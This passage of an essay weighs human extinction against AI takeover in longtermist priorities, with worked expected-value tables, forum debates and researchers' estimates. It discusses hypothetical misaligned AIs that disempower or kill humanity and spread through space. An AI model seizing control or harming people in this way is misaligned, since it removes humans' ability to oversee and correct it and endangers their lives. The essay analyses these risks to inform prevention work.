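| Make surviving futures slightly better | 80% | 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Make surviving futures perfect | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.72 |

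Removing every catastrophe would add 2% of the value of a best feasible future, while raising F to 100% would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising F by 2.5 points, from 10% to 12.5%, would add as much value as removing every catastrophe. One extra point of F adds eight times as much value as one extra point of S.

The figure of 36 depends heavily on the inputs. With 65% for S and 50% for F, raising F to 100% gains only about 1.9 times as much as removing all risk of catastrophe. With 99% for S and 1% for F, it gains 9,801 times as much. MacAskill and Trammell consider this whole range reasonable and settle on roughly 100. These ratios compare the sizes of the possible gains and don't account for how hard each would be to achieve.

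### Where a takeover belongs

In the S × F model, an AI takeover counts as a catastrophe if the AIs' future is worth almost nothing. This is the classic case and probably what most readers picture when they see a 20% risk. But if the AIs' future is worth more than 0.1% of a best feasible future, the takeover counts as survival and lowers F instead. Human coups are classified the same way.

MacAskill and Trammell admit that this can be unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but found the distinction very blurry. They also didn't think that losing control would always make the future worthless, and they want some people to work on improving futures where humans do lose control.

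A rough line is good enough for this comparison. Suppose the 20% risk consists of 5% for empty extinction and 15% for AI takeover, and let t be the value of a future under AI rule.

| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Empty extinction | 5% | 0 |
| AI takeover | 15% | t |
| Survival under human control | 80% | 0.10 |

The expected value of the future is then

0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × t + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 + 0.15t.

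The probabilities are invented, and 5% may be high for empty extinction. In the discussion that Tremlett hosted, Moorhouse put the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth this century at much less than 1%. He counted AIs as survivors and struggled to think of an AI disaster that would leave no AIs behind. MacAskill gave a 1–5% chance of reaching a point of no return, after which intelligent life capable of technology would never again evolve on Earth. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk at about 90% without a global moratorium. He is much more worried about AI than Moorhouse, but he also doubted that AI successors would count as life or matter morally, so much of what he calls extinction would go in the takeover row here.

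Moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to survival gains

0.01 × (0.10 − t).

Moving a point from empty extinction to survival gains 0.001 whatever t is.

| Value of AI rule (t) | What the AIs do with the galaxies | Value of the whole future | Gain from moving one point from takeover to survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of value | 0.080 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05 | Half as much good as humans would | 0.0875 | 0.0005 |
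| 0.10 | As much good as humans would | 0.095 | 0 |
| −0.02 | More harm than good | 0.077 | 0.0012 |

Christiano and Greenblatt both guessed that unaligned AIs would achieve about a quarter of what humans would. That makes t about 0.025 and the gain 0.00075.

Humans waste 90% of the possible value in this example, so t would reach 0.10 even if the AIs wasted just as much. If we expect humans to do little of value with the galaxies, preventing takeover is therefore less valuable, unless t is lower too.

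If t is 0.05, the takeovers no longer count as catastrophes in the S × F model. S rises to 95%, and F becomes

(0.15 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.10) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 9.2%.

The product is 0.0875, the same as in the table. But existential risk has fallen from 20% to 5%, although the estimated probability of AI takeover hasn't changed. The gain from perfecting F is now about 187 times the gain from removing all catastrophe, up from 36. Part of that rise comes from moving takeovers from one category to the other, so it isn't a reason to stop worrying about them.

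### Counting deaths

Someone who cares only about the people now alive can score the same three outcomes by how many of them would be killed. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research suggest that a takeover would kill about half of everyone. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths in the illustration are

- empty extinction: 0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million
- takeover: 0.15 × 4 billion = 600 million.

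Takeover accounts for more expected deaths than empty extinction because it is three times as likely. But moving one percentage point of probability from empty extinction to survival saves 80 million people in expectation, compared with 40 million for takeover. The 89% estimate in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* raises the takeover figure to about 71 million.

A person who mainly wants humanity to continue would instead count the reduction in the chance of human extinction. If a quarter of AI takeovers end in human extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point lowers the chance of extinction by only a quarter of a point.

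| What someone counts | Value of preventing one point of takeover, if preventing one point of empty extinction is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| Total value, if AI rule is worthless | 1 |
| Total value, if AI rule is half as good as human control | 0.5 |
| Total value, if AI rule is as good as human control | 0 |
| Total value, if AI rule is worth −0.02 | 1.2 |
| Deaths of people now alive | 0.5 |
| Survival of the human species | 0.25 |

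Two people can also give an outcome the same weight for unrelated reasons. A totalist who thinks AI rule is half as good as human control gives takeover half the weight of empty extinction, and so does someone who counts only deaths. They would disagree about the value of raising F. An increase from 10% to 11% is worth 0.008 to the totalist, as much as removing eight percentage points of empty extinction, but it doesn't save anyone alive today.

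### When a single number is good enough

Suppose somebody reports only the combined 20%. On average, the outcomes in it are worth

(0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × t) ÷ 0.20 = 0.75t,

so removing one point of the combined risk appears to gain 0.01 × (0.10 − 0.75t). If AI rule is worthless, this is exactly right for both outcomes. If t is 0.05, it comes to 0.000625, which is a quarter too high for takeover and more than a third too low for empty extinction.

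Merging the outcomes is harmless if the difference in value between them is small compared with the gap between either one and survival. It is also harmless if every action being compared lowers both risks in the same proportion, because the same average value then applies to all of them. A treaty that stopped AI development might come close to doing this. But a filter that keeps chatbots from helping to design viruses mostly lowers the risk of empty extinction, while research on AI goals mostly lowers the risk of takeover.

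MacAskill and Trammell's limit of 0.1 percentage points works well if F is 10%. A takeover just within this limit is then worth a hundredth as much as survival, so treating it as worthless produces an error of about 1%. If F is 1%, the bottom of their range, the same takeover is worth a tenth as much as survival and the error grows to about 10%.

How close the values are also depends on who assigns them. If half of humanity would survive a takeover, someone who counts deaths will place it midway between extinction and survival, so a combined figure can mislead them. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AIs that took over would kill everyone and do nothing worthwhile afterwards. Takeover and empty extinction would then be about equally bad, whether one counts deaths or the value of what follows. That may be why people who share their view seldom separate the two.

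### Merging the good futures

A single probability of existential catastrophe also groups together all the futures that avoid one. Bostrom recommended Maxipok, a rule of thumb that tells people who want to do the most good impartially to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that following this rule is safe only if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever people do.

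Bostrom thought that many civilisations might end up on the best track if they started out good enough. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, where a passing object either escapes a planet or falls all the way in. They object that an immortal dictator might not care what was best. They also object that several groups might divide up the galaxies, and the total value could be almost anything, depending on how much each group got. Both objections seem right, and a future worth 10% on average could easily be a mixture of possible outcomes worth many different amounts.

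They split the effect of any action into two parts. Its existential impact comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact comes from changing the value of the futures that avoid one. In their example, small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would lower this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%, because the world would become less diverse and more authoritarian. If the future without the new government is worth F when people survive, the effects are

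- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × F = 0.01F
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95F − F) = −0.05F.

The total is −0.04F, so the world government makes the future worse on balance, although Maxipok recommends it. Someone who counts only deaths might still favour the world government, because it would save 80 million people in expectation.

People who doubt that anything except extinction has permanent effects have a reason to group takeover with survival rather than with extinction. On this view, dictatorships and wars would fade in importance over millions of years, and AIs that took over would still continue a civilisation from Earth. MacAskill and Assadi point out that people who hold this view would have no long-term reason to work on alignment. Both writers reject the view because AIs could enforce the same institutions indefinitely.

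### If someone else would use the space

The calculation so far gives empty extinction a value of 0 because it assumes the galaxies would go unused, but others might use them. MacAskill and Trammell think that if *Homo sapiens* alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years that the planet stays habitable. They also guess that aliens would have about an even chance of settling this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. Mogensen is more doubtful about a second civilisation on Earth because he thinks human-like technological culture is unlikely to evolve again.

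Suppose that others would eventually use half of the space humans would have settled, that they would use it as well as humans would have, and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. The table gives the total value of what happens in that space, regardless of who creates it.

| Outcome | If nobody else would come | If others would use half the space |
|---|---|---|
| Empty extinction | 0 | 0.05 |
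| Worthless AIs take over and spread | 0 | 0 |
| Worthless AIs take over but never leave the Earth | 0 | 0.05 |
| Humans stay in control and spread | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Moving one point from empty extinction to survival now gains only 0.0005, while moving one from takeover by AIs that spread still gains 0.001. For this totalist, preventing such a takeover matters twice as much as preventing empty extinction. The ratio is reversed for someone who counts deaths.

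The S × F model also gives an odd result when worthless AIs spread through space. MacAskill and Trammell measure the difference that life from Earth makes, and these AIs make things worse by 0.05 because they take space that others would have used well. Since that is not close to zero, the takeover would technically count as surviving. MacAskill and Trammell don't want their argument to depend on relabelling takeovers, so they suggest setting zero at a future in which AIs that feel nothing spread through space in pursuit of some pointless goal, as the table does.

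Maxime Riché extends this idea in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring*. He estimates that other civilisations would use 84% of the resources humanity left behind and create about 90% as much value with them as humanity would. Multiplying these gives roughly 75%, so about a quarter of the value would be lost if nobody from Earth settled space. With this estimate, empty extinction in the table is worth about 0.075. Reducing its probability by one percentage point gains 0.00025, while shifting one percentage point from worthless, spreading AI to empty extinction gains 0.00075.

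By that calculation, an AI that kills everyone and then breaks down is far better than one that kills everyone and spreads. This ranking depends on the spreading AIs being worth less than whoever would replace them. Riché points out that an AI needs less ability to destroy humanity if it doesn't have to survive the attempt, so AIs may become able to do that before they can destroy humanity and survive.

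The 84% is also much less certain than it looks. It comes from *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources*, and it depends on which of two theories of rational decision is used. Evidential decision theorists treat a choice as evidence about what exact copies of the chooser will do elsewhere, so they give more weight to universes that contain more copies. Those universes tend to have more civilisations, which would claim most of the space humanity left. Causal decision theorists count only the effects of a choice, which are largest in universes where humanity is alone and can claim the most space. No other civilisation would replace humanity in those universes. Riché's more conservative figure is 64% on the evidential theory, but on the causal theory other civilisations would recover little. Later species on Earth could raise the figure on either theory.

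Riché calls the 90% figure speculative. It largely reflects how little anyone knows about what makes one civilisation better than another. That ignorance is a reason to expect small differences on average, but not to be confident that they are small. Soares, by contrast, guessed that a random alien species would create orders of magnitude less value than humans.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect human settlement to suit our considered preferences better than settlement by others, because those preferences partly depend on human culture and human brains. They conclude that the possibility of replacement should change pessimists' minds more than optimists'. For a pessimist, it is a reason to keep humans around, since others would probably do even worse. For an optimist, it lowers the stakes of human survival if the replacements would be good but not as good as humans, and raises them if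 the replacements would be bad. On balance, they think optimists should moderately lower their estimate of those stakes.

### Which worlds get saved

When people prevent a catastrophe, the world they save may be worse than average, because a world that comes close to destroying itself is probably in poor shape in other ways too. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely kinds of world.

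| | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% |
| Value of the future without one | 19% | 1% |

The average risk is 20% and the average value is 10%, just as before. But 38 of every 40 catastrophes happen in badly run worlds. If people learn that a catastrophe would have happened without their efforts, they should therefore be 95% sure that they live in such a world. The expected value of the future they have saved is

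0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

One point of prevention is then worth about a fifth of what it first seemed to be.

The same discount applies to removing every catastrophe. In this example, the future is already worth

0.5 × 0.98 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.01 ≈ 0.096.

The future would be worth 0.10 without any catastrophes, so preventing them all would gain less than 0.4% of the value of a best feasible future, instead of 2%. Multiplying 80% by 10% gave 0.08, which is too low because it ignores that better worlds survive more often. The figure to use for F is the average over the worlds that survive, about 12%.

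The discount should depend on the danger. An asteroid is as likely to hit a well-run world as a badly run one, so deflecting it saves an average world, worth 10%. A nuclear war or a reckless race to build AI is much more likely in a badly run world.

A world saved from one catastrophe could soon face another, because if the danger was high this year, it may well be high next year too. MacAskill and Trammell add that worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also have a high risk of threats and astronomical suffering. Preventing a catastrophe could then be bad in expectation, even for someone who thinks the future as a whole is better than extinction.

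MacAskill and Trammell also give a reason to expect worlds saved from takeover to be better than average. Nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of computing power can produce with the best possible methods. If it can produce a great deal, AI will advance faster and takeover will be more likely, but the same computing power could also support much more value once people are safe. A world that narrowly avoids takeover may therefore have more potential value than most. They find this argument less convincing than the one about badly run worlds, though they call the question debatable.

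The same correction applies to the value of preventing a takeover. If the world that avoids one is worth only 0.019, moving a percentage point of probability from takeover to survival gains 0.01 × (0.019 − t). It would be inconsistent to lower the value of human control in badly run worlds without also lowering t, because people who govern themselves badly would probably build worse AIs too. If those AIs still achieve a quarter of what the humans would have, t is about 0.005 and preventing the takeover is still worthwhile, though it gains only about a fifth as much as in an average world. If t were left at 0.025, the gain would be slightly negative and a totalist would have no reason to prevent the takeover.

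## Whether separate classes should change priorities

Someone deciding what to work on may not need to separate extinction from takeover. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that whether a takeover has a 10% or 90% chance of ending in extinction "probably shouldn't alter your actions much". Even if everyone survived a takeover, humans would lose control and the galaxies would probably be put to much worse uses. Preventing the takeover would avoid all of these losses.

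In his 2023 argument with Soares, Christiano said that the probability of billions of deaths was unacceptably high whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, so the exact figure barely affected how much he cared about AI risk. He also cares a lot about whether humanity builds an excellent civilisation, not just whether it survives.

They are right about a choice between two ways of preventing takeover, because the death toll scales the benefit of both equally. It matters more when preventing takeover competes with something else. Suppose that delaying AI would cut the chance of takeover by five percentage points, and that safe AI would end the roughly 60 million deaths that now happen each year. If a takeover kills half of everyone, the delay saves

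0.05 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 200 million lives

in expectation. Someone who counts only deaths should then accept a delay of a little over three years. If a takeover kills 90% of people, the delay saves 360 million lives, and that person should accept six years. A totalist who expects AIs to waste the galaxies would wait far longer in either case, so for a totalist Greenblatt's claim holds.

Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome" combines even more outcomes, since it groups takeover with extinction and treats all futures without an existential catastrophe alike. He called it a rule of thumb "at best", so it isn't refuted by a few cases where it leads to a bad choice, such as the world government that makes people safer but civilisation permanently worse. It should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who try to follow something more exact. But Bostrom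 also accepted, in a passage Forethought quotes, that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures range continuously from bad to good.

The rule also has a political advantage. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on whose values should shape the future.

Many projects reduce the risk of several outcomes anyway. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, gives two examples: pausing AI development, which buys time to prepare for all sorts of risks, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, which makes outsiders more likely to hear about those risks in time.

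### Why takeover can't borrow extinction's special status

Many longtermists single out extinction because they doubt that anyone can predict how today's politics will affect the world in a million years. They think the effects of most actions fade over time, but that extinction is permanent. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that this reasoning supports less than people suppose.

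He begins with extinction itself. On his rough odds that another species on Earth or, failing that, aliens would take humanity's place, the chance that nobody comes is at most about

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

Preventing human extinction therefore mostly changes who occupies this part of the universe. If the beings who would otherwise replace humans would on average be as good as humans, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first seemed.

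AIs that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. To justify preventing takeover, people therefore have to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilisation is better than none. MacAskill expects most readers to agree that it would be worse, but he sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to judge whether the long-term future would be better if the United States or China came to dominate the world this century.

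A sceptic could answer that comparing AI takeover with human control is much easier than comparing human futures with one another. Humans and AIs may differ far more than Americans and Chinese do, and people disagree about which country's dominance would be better. MacAskill replies that human futures probably vary enormously in value too. Even if they do, that doesn't show which ones to promote, so a sceptic can consistently keep putting takeover first. But that priority would have to rest on better evidence about takeover, and someone who accepts evidence of that kind can't dismiss all other work on the quality of the future as hopeless in principle.

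### Four kinds of work

| Work | What it mainly changes | What it mostly leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics that could kill everyone | The chance of human extinction, and of empty extinction if no successors would remain | Whose values govern if people survive |
| Preventing takeover | The chance of AI takeover, and of human extinction through takeover | How well humans use the galaxies |
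| Making a takeover less bad | How many people die, or what the AIs do afterwards | The chance of takeover |
| Improving futures under human control | Partial value loss | The chances of extinction and takeover |

Preventing pandemics comes closest to pure work on extinction. Commenting on Hutchinson's post, Tobias Häberli described a biodefence fellowship that his organisation, Pivotal, was starting as more singularly focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects. Even this work has other effects. Greenblatt points out that if there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that one of them would gain from causing mass deaths, for example by starting a pandemic. Better defences against disease could save lives in such an attack even if AIs took over later.

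Another way to make a takeover less bad would be to give AIs some slight concern for people that survives even if the rest of their training fails. MacAskill thinks one reason AIs could keep some humans around is to honor promises made to humans who helped them. If he is right, it might be worth making AIs that keep their word even when they are otherwise badly misaligned. Greenblatt warns that a very small motive would do little to prevent deaths in the takeover itself, when killing people might help the AIs win.

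A totalist would care more about what the AIs did after a takeover, and might try to make sure that any AIs able to take over were at least conscious and wanted others to be happy. This could lead to very bad outcomes, since Tomasik's worst cases involve AIs whose goals are nearly right.

For futures under human control, MacAskill's list of things to work on includes legal rights for AIs, the governance of space, and AI that helps people deliberate. Several proposals in Forethought's critique of Bostrom's rule would postpone permanent decisions. Governments could temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space, or write major treaties to lapse unless renewed. A charter that left most galaxies idle would do far less damage if it expired after thirty years.

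Work to prevent dictatorship could also prevent an AI takeover. In the replies to Hutchinson, a reader called Bella suggested that a dictator might hand more and more control to an AI to stay in power, which would make it easier for the AI to take over.

### Can anyone improve the future on purpose?

The usual objection to trying to make takeovers less bad, or human futures better, is that nobody knows how to do it. People raised this repeatedly in March 2025, when the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a debate week on the subject. The statement under debate was that the next talented person or funder would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Users marked their view on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could add their reasons (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*).

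People disagreed about whether separate classes should change priorities. In the comments collected in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), Buck Shlegeris called increasing the value of good futures probably more important but "much less tractable". Nick Laing thought that work aimed at the future loses nearly all its value within 20 years, but said he could change his mind if somebody showed him such a project from 20 years ago that still mattered.

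Tremlett, who ran the event, doubted that people could choose the values of superintelligent AIs, because what a model writes may not reveal its goals. He was also uneasy about trying, because visions of the future he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. Most moral views, by contrast, recommend preventing extinction. Ozzie Gooen worried that much of this work is close to zero-sum, since capturing 5% more of the universe for utilitarian aims leaves 5% less for everyone else.

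If Tremlett's doubt about AI values is meant to favour preventing takeover, it also counts against much of the research on preventing takeover, which tries to change the goals of future AIs. Maxime Riché asked both Tremlett and Shlegeris whether they thought changing those goals was intractable. The doubt is a stronger objection to giving AIs one particular vision of the good than to getting them to leave people in control.

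MacAskill answers the general objection by arguing that work on AI safety and pandemics looked incredibly intractable a decade ago, and that concerted effort made it tractable. This is a good reason for some people to try, but it isn't evidence that they will succeed. On his suggested figures, one extra point of flourishing is worth eight points of survival, so improving the future is the better choice if it is less than eight times as hard per point. Above that, working on survival is better.

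In the discussion under Hutchinson's post, Vasco Grilo pointed out that even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever, the benefits of an extra donation to the campaign may not, because the ban would probably have come anyway. Grilo estimates that winning the campaign brings cage-free farming forward by three to ten years. Someone who helps to write a good constitution for a future world government might likewise only speed up what others would have done.

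This objection is strong as long as late reforms still work, but it fails if there is a deadline. For example, if governments permanently divide up the stars in a certain year, a reform that would have arrived five years later never takes effect unless people bring it forward in time.

Ben Millwood pointed out that preventing extinction has a huge effect on the long-term future only if the risk is high now and permanently very low later. If humanity faced a 10% risk in every century forever, saving it today would add about ten centuries on average. People who expect the risk to fall usually say that a species spread across many stars is hard to kill. But settling the stars might preserve people's ideas and social structures just as well as their lives. Millwood accepts that someone could still reasonably think that survival is easier to secure than anything else.

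### What the voters were voting on

A footnote to the debate statement defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life from Earth, including AIs. Under that definition, it would not count as extinction if AIs killed every human and survived. William Kiely complained that the footnote completely changed the ordinary meaning. He ignored it and voted "fairly strongly agree".

Owen Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote and disagreed with the statement. He thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but he classed nearly all of it under improving futures in which "we" survive, even if every human dies. He thought the risk of intelligence from Earth literally ending came mostly from future war. Another participant put the chance that a takeover kills basically all humans at about one in three, and said the right vote depended on how to classify the takeovers that don't.

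Tremlett considered amending the footnote so that a takeover by AIs without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that this put a moral judgement into the question and asked what would happen if a small part of the AI system had a little value.

People who agreed about what to fund could therefore vote on opposite sides. Even a large majority would have been hard to interpret, since a vote to reduce extinction could have meant support for biodefence or for AI alignment. Cotton-Barratt himself called the question "not-super-action-guiding", because a lot of work affects both survival and the value of the future. The user jackva went further and saw no clear upside to the debate, arguing that few projects predictably help with one and not the other. But biodefence and the design of space treaties differ a good deal in this respect, and funders have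 to decide how much money each gets.

### The shift away from extinction

By May 2026, Hutchinson, a self-described longtermist, had noticed that other longtermists were much less focused on extinction than they had been a decade earlier. Many had turned their attention to the risk that a few people would use AI to seize extreme power. She thought there were some good reasons for the shift. AI models turned out to understand vague human requests quite well, and when they misbehave, the reason is often easy to understand, as when they cheat to finish a task. AI progress has been fast, but gradual enough for ambitious people to see the opportunity and plan for it. She also thought the American government was in a worse state than people had expected at this stage.

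Other reasons might explain the shift without justifying it. Extreme concentration of power seems plausible to more people than extinction does, so anyone building a broad coalition has an incentive to talk about it. Hutchinson gave risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, but worried that she was partly following fashion.

MacAskill replied that AI safety was never mainly about extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists. He estimated that if AIs disempower humanity, there is at least a 50% chance, and maybe 80% or more, that humans still exist after 2100. He put the chance that an event by 2100 prevents life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, and the chance that one meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%.

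Those two probabilities aren't enough to set priorities, because a meaningful event can still be fairly small. A 1% chance of losing everything puts 1% of expected value at stake, while a 50% chance of an event that changes the value of the future by 1% puts only 0.5% at stake. The larger probability matters more only if the typical event changes the value by over 2% and people can tell which way to influence it. MacAskill accepts that the difficulty of prediction lowers his figure, but not by enough to change his view.

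He also reported a survey from a summit that February, in which 16 people ranked the areas where a highly capable person who could work on anything should go. They put concentration of human power through AI first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second, with risks from biology fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. The ranking also concerned where to add one more person, and he thinks AI safety still gets perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from this community as human power concentration does. A respondent could therefore think takeover the bigger danger and still rank power concentration first.

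### The defence of work on flourishing

Bentham's Bulldog made a similar case in 2026, based largely on how neglected the problem is. By his count, only about ten people work specifically on securing a near-best future, although he thinks failing to reach one is how humanity loses most of the possible value. He argues that if pressing a button had halved the value of the world, more than nine people should be looking for a way to reverse it.

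His simple model, in which survivors can expect 10.9% of the possible value and futures that aren't near-best are 1% as good, also includes a 10% chance of extinction. He calculates that the risk of extinction then costs as much as a fall of 1.9 percentage points in the chance of a near-best future. His own assumptions give a smaller figure:

0.10 × 0.109 ÷ (0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

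The correction helps his case, since an even smaller improvement in survivors' prospects would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

He takes seriously the objection that people today may be like cavemen, who could have done nothing useful for the far future. He answers that people today, unlike cavemen, may soon either begin settling space or set up institutions that forbid it, and that either decision would be very hard to undo.

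When MacAskill announced his essay series in 2025, one reader objected that people who study AI alignment for longer tend to grow more pessimistic, so it is rash to think humanity's chance of survival is already close to its maximum. MacAskill replied that his argument doesn't depend on the risk of catastrophe being low. If survivors can expect only 10% of the possible value, there is more to gain from improving their futures than from eliminating that risk, as long as it is below 90%.

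The same reader's better objection was that solving alignment would probably bring near-optimal flourishing as well, because most people would choose it if they had long enough to think. In that case, survivors can expect far more than 10%, and separate work on flourishing would add little. The disagreement is then about what people with obedient AIs would choose, and a lower estimate of takeover risk wouldn't resolve it.

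### Telling people that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares put "everyone dies" in the title of their book because they expect it to happen. Greenblatt expects only about a quarter of takeovers to end in extinction, so someone with his views would mislead people by saying the same.

In the 2023 exchange between Christiano and Soares, another participant argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies. The participant said that if the claim of near-certain death is false, using it to frighten people would be deceptive, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill 100% of humans. Soares denied misleading anyone. He said his essay explained why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them, and left it to other writing to argue that AI would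 be indifferent. He agreed, however, that nobody should say "humanity will die" when they mean that humans will be confined to the Solar System with poor technology, an outcome he thought unlikely.

A milder warning can mislead too. One participant worried that people told AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone would imagine that otherwise the survivors would live long, happy lives in a small utopia. They might prefer that gamble to a long pause and death from old age. Christiano thought that whether the risk was 50% or 95% made little practical difference to how alarmed people should be. He considered losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying about 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% chance.

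The figure does matter to people who might accept a delay. They need to know how likely they are to die, what their lives would be like if they survived, and whether they could ever take back control. The claim that "everyone dies" would settle these questions, but only if it is true. If the warning rests on that claim, a critic who shows that AIs would probably spare a few million people will seem to have refuted all of it.

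One writer on the forums prefers the term "violent misaligned AI takeover", meaning a takeover in which many people die or are harmed. The term is clumsy, but it applies whether or not anyone survives. Christiano used plainer words in his statement on joining the OpenAI board, where he warned of irreversible loss of control and added that most people could die.

Few people outside these circles want to hear extinction weighed against the lost value of distant galaxies. jackva feared that discussing such trade-offs publicly would make effective altruists look out of touch and drive away allies. Tremlett replied that he had meant the debate for the forum's own readers. People can reasonably leave the value of distant galaxies out of a public warning, since most listeners have enough reason to fear a takeover without it. But anyone who wants a long delay mainly because of that value should say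 so when asking others to accept the delay.
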